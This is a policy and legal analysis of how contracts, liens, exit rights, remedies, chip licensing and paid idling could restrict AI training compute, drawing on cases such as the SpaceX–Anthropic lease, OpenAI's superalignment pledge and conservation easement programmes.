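A software licence can bind a chip's later owners as well as its first buyer. An Nvidia graphics card needs Nvidia's driver, a program that lets the computer operate the card, and Nvidia licenses the driver rather than selling it. Since the end of 2017, the driver licence for GeForce cards, which Nvidia makes mainly for gamers, has excluded use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. Later owners also need the driver, so the same term applies to them. *The New Servitudes* (Van Houweling, 2008) had already discussed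 software whose terms limit what buyers can do with it.

The GeForce clause benefits Nvidia commercially by steering data centres towards more expensive cards, but a clause against unsafe training could take the same form. Users might avoid such a clause by keeping an older driver that came with an older licence. If they broke it, the licensor may have only a contract claim, because a federal appeals court held in a 2010 case about the game *World of Warcraft* that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the forbidden act involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. Only the licensor can enforce the term, so outsiders would depend on Nvidia's willingness to do so.

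Cloud terms of service apply directly to users, and the provider can enforce them by cutting off a customer's services, as Microsoft did with the Israeli defence unit. The provider can also require customers to impose the same rules on their own users. But it normally writes the terms itself and reserves the right to change them. Customers learn that a rule has been relaxed when the provider publishes the change, and nobody else has a right to object. A foundation that wants a rule to last needs a separate contract in which the provider promises to keep the rule in its terms and to apply it.

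Limits on use could also be attached to the data centre, which can't be moved even if its chips can. A landlord such as Lancium could write a limit on the kind of computing into its ground lease, and the limit would bind anyone who took over that lease. The chips' owner might move them elsewhere, but sites with enough power and cooling for a large cluster are scarce. No conservation statute covers such a limit, so it would have to rest on the lease or on the older law of covenants between neighbouring landowners.

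None of these substitutes prevents the two sides from agreeing to change the contract, as Microsoft and OpenAI did with their cap on model size. The easement addresses this problem by having a holder with no commercial stake. A charity can similarly be a full party to a chip contract, with its own right to sue, and the contract can require its consent to any change. The restriction is still not a property right, but the owner and its customers cannot drop it on their own.

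A lender's security interest in chips can survive their sale. If the lender has filed a notice with a state office, a buyer of used machines generally takes them subject to that claim, unless the seller is in the business of selling such goods. The holder of a restriction could use the same system. The owner would agree to pay a sum if it broke the restriction or sold the chips to someone who refused to sign, and would pledge the chips as security for that debt. The buyer would not inherit the restriction, but it would risk losing the chips to the holder. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI chips, and a bank that had already lent against them would have the first claim.

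### Payments to switch off

Some contracts already pay computing businesses to stop work, though their purpose is to reduce demand on the electricity grid. The best-known case is Riot Platforms, which mines bitcoin in Texas. Its machines compete with other miners' machines to earn new coins by performing calculations. The Block's *Riot compensated $30 million to shut off Texas bitcoin miners in August* (2023) reported that Riot received a record $31.7 million in credits that August and cut its power use by more than 95% when demand peaked.

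The money came from two kinds of contract, which Riot Platforms' *Riot Produces 333 Bitcoin While Realizing Expanded Benefits of Power Strategy* (2023) describes separately. Riot had bought electricity in advance under long-term contracts, and when a heatwave pushed up the market price, it stopped its machines and sold the power back to the grid at that price. These sales earned $24.2 million, according to the Texas Tribune's *Texan Bitcoin miners profit by using less electricity* (2024), compared with $8.6 million from the 300 bitcoins it sold that month. The rest of the money came from programmes in which the state's grid operator, ERCOT, pays large users to reduce demand.

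CNBC reported in a headline that Texas had paid Riot Platforms $31.7 million to shut down. *Riot Responds to Recent Inquiries Regarding Its Power Strategy* (2023) disputed this and put ERCOT's payment at about $7 million. Riot had an interest in playing down the public's share, but it was right to separate ERCOT's payment from the other three-quarters or so of the money, which came from reselling electricity when prices were high. Riot said it had made more than 84,000 megawatt-hours available, so it earned about $290 for each megawatt-hour resold. If the price of electricity had fallen, Riot would have earned more by mining, and these contracts left it free to resume.

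AI companies have begun to make similar deals. In August 2025 Google announced agreements with two American utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce its data centres' power demand by postponing or slowing some machine-learning work when the grid is strained. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires large new users to cut their demand in a grid emergency. It also provides for a scheme that pays for voluntary reductions before an emergency begins, so a data centre in Texas may be subject to both the requirement and a voluntary contract.

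These agreements limit how much power a site draws during certain hours, but not what it computes, and they barely reduce how much it computes. A data centre that switched off completely for 100 hours a year would lose a little over 1% of its time. A training run can save its progress, stop and resume, so a developer could honour such a contract in full and finish its largest model a few days late. The operator may also be able to send urgent work to another site. Google chose machine learning for its agreements because some of that work can wait.

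Even so, the power contracts show a practical advantage of paying for idle chips. The utility already has a meter at the site that can confirm a building is drawing almost no power, so a promise to leave a whole building switched off is much easier to check than a promise to avoid one kind of training. If only part of a site must stay off, that part needs its own meter. A longer shutdown would also need a much larger payment than miners receive, because AI chips earn far more per unit of electricity.

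### A sample contract for 50,000 chips

The following outline applies these methods to a cloud company's cluster of 50,000 chips, each about as fast as an Nvidia H100. A foundation pays the company to restrict how the chips are used, and a separate charity holds the restriction. "Established" means that businesses or land trusts already use the clause for a similar purpose. "Untested" means that no known contract over AI chips uses the clause this way.

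| Clause | Draft term | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted use | The owner may use the chips only for listed purposes: running models for the public, scientific computing, and training models of up to 10^26 operations | Established in form, in land deeds and cloud terms; untested as a promise to a charity |
| Training total | Training may take up no more than a quarter of the working chips' hours | Untested |
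| Idle chips | 10,000 of the 50,000 chips stay switched off, in a hall with its own power meter | Established for hours at peak demand; untested for years |
| Other chips | The owner will not offer excluded users its other chips, or chips it buys later | Established between companies, as limits on competing; untested for this purpose |
| Holder | An independent charity may enforce every clause, and no change takes effect without its consent; a named successor replaces it if it closes | Established for land; untested for chips |
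| Inspection | The holder gets serial numbers, power readings and job records monthly, and visits without notice | Established for counting chips and reading meters; untested for proving what a chip computed |
| Existing rights | Tenants and lenders sign before the contract starts | Established |
| Sale | The owner sells chips only to a buyer who signs the same contract, and pledges the chips as security | Established as separate clauses; untested in combination |
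| Term | Five years, covering any replacement chips at the site | Five-year terms are established; covering replacements is untested |
| Payment | The foundation pays quarterly after each clean inspection and keeps back a fifth until the end | Established |
| Enforcement fund | The foundation sets aside money for the holder's inspections and lawsuits | Established for land; untested for chips |
| Remedy | The owner loses unpaid sums, repays earlier ones and accepts a court order to stop; after a serious breach the holder may lease the chips to permitted users | Withholding payment is established; the holder's lease is untested |

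The restricted-use clause follows a drafting pattern in WeConservePA's *Addressing Climate Change and Carbon Sequestration in Conservation Easements*. Its model deed forbids everything, then lists what the owner may do and gives the holder discretion over unforeseen cases. This suits computing, where a list of forbidden uses would soon be out of date. To handle change, the American Farmland Trust's deed leaves details to a management plan, which the parties revise at least every ten years without amending the deed. A chip contract could put its technical limits in a similar plan, but the parties would need to review them at least once a year.

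Flexible terms also make a contract more likely to last. Pessar studied easements that require organic farming and found that rigid terms can make a farm unprofitable, which causes problems for its owner, its tenants and the land trust. A cloud company that could not adapt its permitted uses to the market would have a strong reason to try to get out of the contract.

The limit on total training restricts how many models the owner can train, which a cap on each model does not. At the peak speed of an H100, the full cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days, so its owner could train about thirty models of that size in a year. With 10,000 chips switched off and training limited to a quarter of the remaining chip-hours, the owner could do as much training as 10,000 chips running all year. That is enough for six such models at peak speed, and fewer in practice.

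Lenders could be the hardest to persuade. A bank that has lent against the hardware expects all of it to earn rent. The idle hall alone would lose about $350 million a year in rent at $4 per chip-hour, so the bank would want the foundation's payments to go towards the loan. The farmland deed addresses a related problem by giving the holder a right to buy the land if the owner borrows more than the land is worth as a farm. A chip contract could instead forbid new borrowing above the cluster's value under the restriction.

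Breaches are also hard to remedy. If the owner trains a forbidden model, the foundation suffers no financial loss that a court could easily measure. The parties can agree on a sum in advance, but American courts refuse to enforce one that punishes the breach instead of estimating the loss. Requiring the owner to repay money already received is safer because the amount is easy to calculate. The lack of a measurable loss may help the foundation obtain a court order, since judges are more willing to stop a breach that money would not put right. But the order has to come before training ends, and a forbidden run could finish in two weeks. A foundation that reads the job records once a month might not learn of the run until the model was complete.

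## How long a compute agreement binds

A foundation that signs a five-year contract with a cloud company may get five years of restraint or only three months, depending on four things. The first is the stated term, which is the period for which the parties plan to perform. The second is any exit right, which lets a party end the contract early without breaching it. The third is the remedy, which is what a party that breaches the contract has to pay or do. The fourth is whether a breach would be noticed, since a party can't seek a remedy for a breach it doesn't know about.

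A contract can be strong in most respects and still fail to bind because of one weak term. Suppose an owner must pay a heavy sum if it leases chips to a forbidden customer, but may cancel the contract on 90 days' notice. It can give notice, wait 90 days, then lease to that customer lawfully and owe nothing.

### The SpaceX and Anthropic agreements

The agreements between SpaceX and Anthropic are unusually well documented because both companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its share sale, by early June the deal extended beyond Colossus 1 to the newer Colossus II and covered about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. The price of $1.25 billion a month is about $5.27 per chip-hour. The published terms then changed several times.

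| Date in 2026 | Who described the terms | Payment | When either party could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX, in its first public prospectus | $1.25 billion a month to May 2029, less in May and June | On 90 days' notice |
| 28 May | Musk, on X | Not given | On 90 days' notice, after a 180-day lease |
| Early June | SpaceX, in its amended prospectus | As on 20 May | On 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
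| 26 October | Anthropic, in its registration statement | Up to $120.5 billion in total, at about $3.1 billion a month after full delivery | On 90 days' notice, after lock-ins that end in January and March 2027 |

Musk's posts contradicted the impression that Anthropic had leased SpaceX's compute for three years. He wrote that SpaceX had not committed to a multi-year lease of Colossus and that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026) also quoted his promise of "a reasonable off-ramp" and his warning that SpaceX might need the compute back if supply became very tight. The following week, SpaceX added the initial three-month period to its prospectus, as Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported.

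The amended prospectus supports a minimum of about six months, with three months before anyone could give notice and three months of notice. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* interprets Musk's 180 days in the same way. Read literally, a 180-day lease followed by 90 days' notice would last at least nine months.

Because of the exit right, a deal that the press valued at nearly $45 billion firmly committed Anthropic to $7.5 billion at most, and to less once the reduced fees of May and June are counted. Cape Fear Advisors, in its newsletter series on company filings, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, calculated that SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google together could require payment of only about $9 billion out of a headline $75 billion. That figure counts Anthropic's notice period from the day of signing, and including the initial three months would raise it to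 about $13 billion.

The short notice period also helped keep the contracts out of public view. A company that sells shares must file any contract on which its business substantially depends, and on 29 May the SEC's staff asked SpaceX how it had considered that rule. SpaceX argued in reply that it was not dependent on Anthropic, because either side could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences" and other customers would readily take the capacity (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). Investors therefore got a summary of the terms instead of the contracts.

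Between May and October the two companies amended the agreements, raising the possible total first to $84.5 billion and then to $120.5 billion. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) notes that the larger figure is a ceiling on spending, not guaranteed revenue. Anthropic expects full delivery in December. Even if both agreements then ran until the end of June 2027, it would pay about $22 billion from December onwards, less than a fifth of the ceiling. The ceiling may imply a later end date. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that, at $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would not reach it until the second half of 2029, after the original term ends.

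There are no reports that either company has given notice. The Argentine news site Infobae had found none by mid-November, and the October terms do not allow either party to cancel before January. Anthropic gave only the months in which the lock-ins expire, so estimates of the earliest possible end differ. Cape Fear Advisors counts 90 days from the start of each month and arrives at early April and the end of May 2027, while Infobae counts from the end of each month and arrives at late April and late June.

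On 11 November an account on X claimed, in a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts, that the SpaceX contract would not continue beyond the middle of 2027. Neither company confirmed this. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pourrait abandonner rapidement son partenariat avec SpaceX*, Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to take the compute back but expected the opposite. The rumoured date roughly matches the earliest exit date, so the rumour could reflect a real plan or just somebody's reading of the prospectus.

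Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much harder to leave. Infobae, citing the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, reports that the parties mostly cannot cancel them unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. Anthropic must also pay for capacity it does not use.

These contracts bind for longer than SpaceX's, but they secure a supply of compute rather than limit it. A developer that decided to slow down would have to keep paying for chips until the term ended, which gives it a reason to keep using them. Anthropic could stop paying SpaceX by the middle of 2027. The right to exit quickly could therefore make it easier for developers to agree to a pause, although it would defeat a contract meant to restrict the owner.

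### The right to take compute back after harm to humanity

Musk claimed that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026) called this a "Humanity Clause" and said Musk could evict Anthropic "in a heartbeat", though it qualified the claim with "allegedly" and "reportedly". But the published exit terms suggest that ending the agreement would require months of notice.

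SpaceX's summary of the agreements in its amended prospectus covers the price, the term, the notice period and Anthropic's ownership of its models and data, but mentions no right to reclaim compute because of harm. The passage from Anthropic's registration statement that Cape Fear Advisors quotes doesn't mention one either. A summary can leave out a clause, so the right may still exist, but the main evidence for it is Musk's own post.

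It is also unclear who would judge whether Anthropic had done harm. If SpaceX decides, it would be judging a competitor, since it sells a rival model. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also changed his mind about Anthropic quickly. He called its Claude models "misanthropic and evil" in February and wrote in July that he had been "clearly wrong" about the company. If a court or an arbitrator decides, the dispute could easily last longer than 90 days.

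The right was nearly redundant under the June terms because of the 90-day exit, but the October lock-ins make such a clause more useful. Until the lock-ins expire, the clause might be SpaceX's only way out unless Anthropic broke the contract. After that, it would matter only if it let SpaceX act immediately instead of waiting 90 days, which is a long time to leave a dangerous model running.

### Hold-up

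Hold-up occurs when one party to a deal uses the other's dependence to reopen the terms after the other has committed itself. A developer that builds its products around a supplier's chips can't move them quickly. If the contract lets the supplier leave, the supplier can threaten to do so unless the developer pays more.

Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture investor, said on the *All-In* podcast in November that if data-centre capacity became scarce, SpaceX could cancel the agreements and sign new ones at two to three times the price, and Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. According to *马斯克回应 SpaceX 与 Anthropic 算力协议*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Palihapitiya was assuming that newly elected Democratic governors would withdraw tax breaks and slow construction. In Texas, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had campaigned for a pause in approving new data centres.

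Two to three times the December rate would be $6.2 billion to $9.3 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or less than $4 billion a month, so it could pay that much only if it kept growing very fast.

SpaceX's contract with Google suggests that the size of the increase is plausible. Cape Fear Advisors reports that in June Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, or roughly $11.46 per chip-hour. That is more than twice Anthropic's rate under the original terms. Google may be getting newer chips, however, so rising rents may not explain the whole gap.

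Hold-up in the strict sense is whatever SpaceX could charge above the market rent, so some of the increase that Palihapitiya described would not count. If rents had tripled everywhere, Anthropic would be paying what any new customer pays. Suppose equivalent chips rent for *m* a month elsewhere, and moving would cost Anthropic *s* for each month of a new contract, in lost sales and engineers' time. SpaceX could ask for up to *m* + *s*. If finding another tenant would cost SpaceX *v* on the same monthly basis, Anthropic could refuse to pay more than *m* − *v*. A short notice period raises both *s* and *v*, because each side has less time to prepare.

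Musk replied that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap, and that neither side should complain about the result. IT之家 adds that Anthropic could renegotiate or leave if the capacity it has ordered from Amazon, Google and Microsoft arrived early.

SpaceX also has a lot to lose. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer that supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, about $5 billion. By late November, more than half of SpaceX's revenue came from renting compute to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). SpaceX told the SEC that it could use the capacity for its own models if Anthropic left. But its engineers had run into delays between sites and mismatched chips when they tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according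 to Bloomberg reporting cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin 2026). These problems make a threat to take the chips back for Grok less credible, but not a threat to rent them to someone else.

Hold-up would be a worse problem for a foundation that pays an owner to leave chips idle. Anthropic can respond to a threat by moving its business, which would lose SpaceX the rent, but a foundation has no business to move, and an owner released from the restriction could earn the higher rent at once. The owner would also be more tempted to leave as the price of compute rose, much as farmers return conserved land to crops after their contracts expire. The foundation's best protection is to bar the owner from leaving during the term, or to make leaving expensive.

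### Promises that nobody outside can enforce

In July Musk promised on X never to cut off Anthropic's compute "in a way that hurt them badly". Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is ‘Clear AI Leader’* reported that he cited his companies' record of helping competitors, such as opening Tesla's chargers to other cars. A court would be unlikely to treat a reply on social media as overriding a written right to cancel, though the promise may be sincere and breaking it would embarrass him. Two promises by AI developers about their own compute show how little such statements bind.

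In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date to this work over the next four years. The pledge could mean a fifth of those chips at any given moment, or a fifth of a fixed total that OpenAI could hand over at any time before July 2027. Because it covered only compute secured by July 2023, the pledged share of OpenAI's total compute would shrink as the company grew.

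OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his group had been struggling for compute. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the 20%. In July 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company.

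Altman's version was broader than the original, because "safety efforts" can include work on current products that the superalignment team did not do. He gave no figures for chip-hours used, so outsiders could not check whether either version had been met. The researchers who were supposed to receive the compute had no contract for it. A contract with an independent laboratory could have fixed a number of chip-hours per quarter and given the laboratory a right to sue for them.

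Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company would not help anyone by stopping training while others went ahead.

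Kaplan's argument has merit, since a developer that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful one. But competition was already fierce when Anthropic made the commitment, and a promise that lapses when competitors press ahead gives no protection when it is hardest to keep. Anthropic could have signed a contract with a customer or a charity that required it to pause, much as Microsoft bound itself by contract when it accepted OpenAI's cap. It would have had to persuade its investors to accept the risk.

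### What the law adds

The usual remedy for breach of contract is damages, a sum meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other had performed. If an owner wrongly cuts off a tenant, the tenant can normally claim the difference between its old rent and the cost of renting equivalent chips.

An exit right limits this sum. Courts generally award damages only up to the date when the breaching party could lawfully have left. Suppose that, after the lock-ins, SpaceX cut off Anthropic without notice and market rents were double the contract price. SpaceX would owe about $9.3 billion in extra rent for the 90-day notice period and nothing for the two years after it. Commercial contracts also often exclude lost profits, which could be a developer's largest loss.

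The other remedy is a court order to perform. American judges can be persuaded to grant one when scarcity means that money would not be enough. In *Laclede Gas v. Amoco Oil* (1975), a federal appeals court ordered Amoco to resume supplying propane under a long-term contract, partly because Laclede was unlikely to find another supplier willing to commit for as long. The court enforced the contract even though Laclede could cancel it and Amoco could not. A developer that lost a long, non-cancellable reservation during a chip shortage could make a similar argument. If the provider could cancel on 90 days' notice, the order would secure only three months of supply.

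Parties can also write their own remedies into a contract. If SpaceX fails to deliver the promised GPUs to Google by 30 September 2026, and still has not done so after a one-month grace period, Google may leave the contract or take fewer chips for a proportionately lower fee. Google does not need a court to enforce this, because it can stop paying for what it did not get.

A compute restriction could also let the owner leave by paying an exit fee. SpaceX accepted such a fee in April 2026, when it agreed to supply compute to Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, and took an option to buy the company. If SpaceX ended the option agreement, it would owe a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion in deferred fees for services. Courts are more likely to enforce a price for a lawful exit than a penalty for a breach, although they may treat an exit fee as a penalty if it has the same effect.

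Bankruptcy can override much of this. Under section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a bankrupt company may, with the court's approval, keep the unfinished contracts that help it and reject the rest. In *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a rejection counts as a breach and does not cancel rights the other party already has. Justice Kagan gave the example of a dealer that leases a photocopier to a law firm and promises to service it. If the dealer goes bankrupt and rejects the contract, it can stop servicing the copier but can't take it back while the firm keeps paying.

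A compute customer is usually in a weaker position than the law firm, because the chips are in the owner's building and run on the owner's power. Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, asked to reject its contract to host machines for Celsius, a crypto lender that was itself bankrupt. The two then agreed that Core Scientific would switch off more than 37,000 of the machines. Celsius owned them but could not use them without electricity.

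A charity that holds a restriction on a bankrupt owner's chips would be even worse off. The owner could reject the contract, leaving the charity to claim damages alongside the other unsecured creditors, who often recover only part of what they are owed. The owner could also ask the court for permission to sell the chips free of the restriction. A conservation easement would normally survive the owner's bankruptcy because it is a permanent property right in the land. If the owner pledged the chips as security for its debt to the charity, as in the sample contract, the charity would at least have a claim on their value.

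Lenders already hold such claims on chips. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips in 2023, and many specialist cloud companies have since borrowed the same way. After a default, American commercial law lets a secured lender take the equipment or disable it in place without going to court, provided the lender does not breach the peace. If the borrower files for bankruptcy first, the lender cannot do either until the court allows it.

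Lenders have used this power over bitcoin mining machines. In August 2022 Stronghold Digital Mining agreed to hand about 26,000 of them to its lender, NYDIG, to cancel $67.4 million of debt. A lender that takes over AI chips will want to sell or rent them to whoever pays most, and it has not itself promised to restrict access. Tenants protect themselves with a non-disturbance agreement, in which the lender promises to honour the lease if it takes the chips. The holder of a compute restriction would need the lender to make the same promise about the restriction before the borrower defaults.

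### What technology could add

These remedies depend on somebody noticing the breach. A tenant who is cut off knows within minutes, but a party that paid an owner not to train a certain kind of model may never find out that the owner trained one in secret.

Usage reports, such as the monthly job records in the sample contract, are the easiest help to get from an owner. But the owner writes them, and an owner that trains a forbidden model has a strong reason to leave it out. An inspector can catch crude omissions by comparing the reports with power readings, but these readings are much better at showing whether a cluster is busy than what it is computing.

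Outside inspectors have begun to work inside AI developers. Six employees of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, have access to Anthropic's internal tools and systems, though Anthropic may redact certain confidential information. They evaluate AI systems and do not check compliance with a compute contract, and Anthropic let them in voluntarily. An inspector under such a contract would need a right of access that the owner could not withdraw if the inspector's questions became unwelcome.

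Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check training itself. Each chip would occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the developer would record the data and steps it used. An inspector would then read the fingerprints from a sample of chips and recompute parts of the record to see whether they match. A developer could not easily invent a harmless training run that produced the same fingerprints. The method is still a research proposal, and it would need changes to the chips' software and a reliable count of the chips.

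Chips that need a renewable licence could stop a breach as well as reveal it. The maker would install a public key in each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. The licence issuer would use the matching private key to sign a licence for, say, 1,000 hours of operation. The chip would check the signature, count down the hours, and slow down or stop when they ran out. To renew the licence, the owner would have to show that it had kept to the agreement.

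Under an ordinary contract, an owner in a dispute can keep using the chips until somebody gets a court order, but chips that need licences would stop working unless the issuer was satisfied. A restriction could therefore outlast even a sale or a bankruptcy. The chips would have to resist owners who load old firmware or tamper with the hardware, and a stolen private key would defeat the system.

Some of the technology needed to enforce these agreements already exists. Nvidia's software for dividing one GPU among several virtual machines requires users to renew a licence and slows their work if they don't. But the licence protects Nvidia's revenue and isn't designed to stop an owner determined to get around it. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software to help data centres track their chips, including their location. It has publicly opposed building "kill switches" into its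 hardware, however, arguing that hackers and hostile governments could use them.

Licences would also create a new risk of hold-up. The owner would have spent billions of dollars on chips that stop working without a signature, and the issuer could demand new terms at every renewal. The contract could reduce this risk by specifying exactly what the owner must show to renew, and by requiring signatures from any three of five independent bodies, so that no single body could shut down a cluster.

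## What owners must be paid and what the payment achieves

Inspections and licences in a voluntary contract have no effect unless an owner signs. The lowest payment an owner would accept is its reservation price. For an owner paid to leave chips idle, this is roughly the income it gives up minus the costs it saves by not running them. Even a payment that high may achieve little if the chips would have stood idle anyway or if other companies buy more chips to make up for them.

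### The price of an idle chip

SpaceX's lease to Anthropic provides a public price for a very large block of compute. At the June rate of $5.27 per chip-hour, SpaceX receives about $3,850 a month for each chip. It would lose about $4.6 billion in rent by leaving 100,000 of these chips idle for a year.

The hourly price per GPU should be based on the combined count of about 325,000 GPUs at both Colossus sites, because the passage of SpaceX's first prospectus that Willison (2026) reproduced already applied the monthly fee of $1.25 billion to both. Dividing the fee by the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 alone would overstate the price, at $7.78 an hour.

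The same calculation isn't yet possible for the October terms. *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally?* (Schneider, 2026), on finanzen.net, compares the new fee of about $3.1 billion a month with the old one but gives no new chip count. Spread over 325,000 chips, the new fee would be about $13 per chip per hour, more than Google pays SpaceX, so Anthropic is probably getting more chips, newer chips or both. The new fee would rent about 806,000 chips at Anthropic's original rate and about 370,000 at Google's.

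The rate of $5.27 covers ordinary processors, very large data storage and fast networking as well as GPUs, according to the revised prospectus quoted in *SpaceX*, by the financial newsletter robonomics. The rate still falls within the range of other 2026 prices. Silicon Data, which tracks chip rents, found that an H100 cost nearly $3 an hour in August, up from just under $2 in January, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. The newer B200 cost between $5.50 and $5.80.

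Customers pay more to rent chips immediately and without a long commitment. Nebius, a specialist cloud company, raised its on-demand prices on 1 October to $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $9.50 for a B300, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

| Price in 2026 | Per chip-hour | Rent lost by idling 100,000 chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| H100, market rent in August | About $3 | $2.6 billion |
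| H100, on demand at Nebius from October | $4.50 | $3.9 billion |
| Anthropic's lease, June terms | $5.27 | $4.6 billion |
| B200, market rent in August | $5.50 to $5.80 | $4.8 to $5.1 billion |
| B300, on demand at Nebius from October | $9.50 | $8.3 billion |
| Google's contract with SpaceX | $11.46 | $10.0 billion |

The on-demand figures overstate lost income, because a provider earns them only while somebody rents the chip. Google's rate may include a premium for speed, since Google described the deal as "bridge capacity" to meet demand it had not expected (quoted in Mint, *Elon Musk's SpaceX secures $920 million monthly Google deal*).

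Switching chips off saves the owner very little. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that the site's computing equipment uses 340 megawatts, or about 1.5 kilowatts for each of its 220,000 GPUs. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, switching off a chip saves about 12 cents an hour, roughly 2% of the rent. The owner has already paid for the chips and buildings and can't get that money back by turning them off.

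Some owners would accept less than the market rent in return for guaranteed payments. Both of SpaceX's big tenants, for example, can eventually leave on 90 days' notice, so a foundation that guaranteed five years of payments would reduce the company's risk. A company that runs its own products on its chips would want more than the market rent, because it presumably earns more that way than it would by renting the chips out. If a tenant already has the right to use the chips, the payment must also cover the profit the tenant makes after paying rent.

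### Who accepts a uniform offer first

Suppose a foundation offers every owner $2.50 per chip-hour to leave chips idle for a year, and three owners consider the offer. The H100 and B200 rents below are close to Silicon Data's figures, and the peak speeds are approximate. The other numbers are invented.

| Owner's chips | Peak speed (H100 = 1) | Share of hours in use | Rent per hour of use | Reservation price per hour |
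|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, released in 2020 | 0.3 | 50% | $1.50 | $0.75 |
| H100, released in 2022 | 1 | 60% | $3.00 | $1.80 |
| B200, released in 2024 | 2.3 | 100% | $5.50 | $5.50 |

The owners of the A100s and the H100s accept, while the owner of the B200s refuses. The foundation has signed up the slowest chips and the ones that were idle for much of the year. Half of the A100 hours it pays for would have been idle anyway, so that contract's additionality is 50%. Because the A100 is also slow, the foundation pays almost $17 to remove as much computing as one H100 can do in an hour. It pays $4.17 for the same amount through the H100 contract, and would have paid about $2.40 if it had offered $5.50 to the B200 owner alone.

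SpaceX chose what to lease in much the same way. Constantin writes that it rented out Colossus 1 after failing to make the site work well for Grok, and Mint quotes the company as saying that its cloud contracts let it "monetise unused compute capacity". If somebody had paid SpaceX to leave some of its chips idle, it would probably have offered the ones at Colossus 1.

But those chips were still valuable to Anthropic, which wanted all of them. A foundation that had paid SpaceX in April to leave Colossus 1 idle might have prevented a very large lease at a low price, or paid for nothing if no tenant was coming, and it could not have known which. Paying owners is cheap in a chip surplus but changes little, while in a shortage it has more effect at a much higher price.

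Forest programmes have the same problem, and researchers measured the result in Uganda. *Cash for Carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat, Lambin and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial in 121 villages. In 60 of them, forest owners could earn 70,000 Ugandan shillings (about $28) per hectare per year if they did not clear their trees. Owners in the other 61 villages received no offer. About a third of the eligible owners joined.

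Satellite images showed that tree cover fell over two years by 4.2% in the villages with the offer and by 9.1% in the others. The researchers compared whole groups of villages, including owners who had turned the money down, so the result does not depend on what kind of owner chose to join. They found no evidence that participants had moved their clearing to nearby land. They valued the delay in carbon emissions at 2.4 times the programme's cost.

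Even in this successful programme, most of the money probably paid for trees that would have survived anyway, since villages without the offer kept more than 90% of their tree cover over the two years. The programme was still worthwhile because the payment was small compared with the value of the carbon in the trees it saved. A foundation that pays for idle chips has to match a commercial rent, and it has no accepted estimate of the harm avoided per chip-hour to justify the cost.

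The trial also could not show whether the payments increased clearing elsewhere. If less clearing in the 60 villages had raised the price of timber slightly, owners in the other villages would have had a reason to cut more. Comparing the two groups would not have revealed this extra cutting, and could have made the payments look more effective than they were. The programme was probably too small to move prices much, but one large enough to matter for AI would be large enough to do so.

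### Finding reservation prices by bidding

A buyer that doesn't know how much owners would accept can ask them to bid. The US Department of Agriculture has done this since the 1980s through the Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to take fragile cropland out of production and plant grass or trees on it. Contracts last 10 to 15 years.

In a general sign-up, a farmer offers a field, describes what she will plant and names the yearly rent she wants, up to a maximum based on local rents for similar soil. The department scores the offer on its Environmental Benefits Index, which gives points for benefits such as wildlife habitat, cleaner water and reduced erosion, and extra points for a lower rent. It ranks the offers nationally, chooses a cut-off score and pays each successful farmer the rent she asked for. The department can therefore choose a field with a higher rent over one with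 a lower rent if protecting it does more good.

Farmers have a reason to ask for more than the lowest rent they would accept, because they receive what they ask for. In the 1980s, before the index existed, many worked out the highest rent the department would accept in their area and bid close to it. Kirwan, Lubowski and Roberts (2005), in *How Cost-Effective Are Land Retirement Auctions?*, estimated that 10% to 40% of the programme's payments exceeded what farmers would have accepted.

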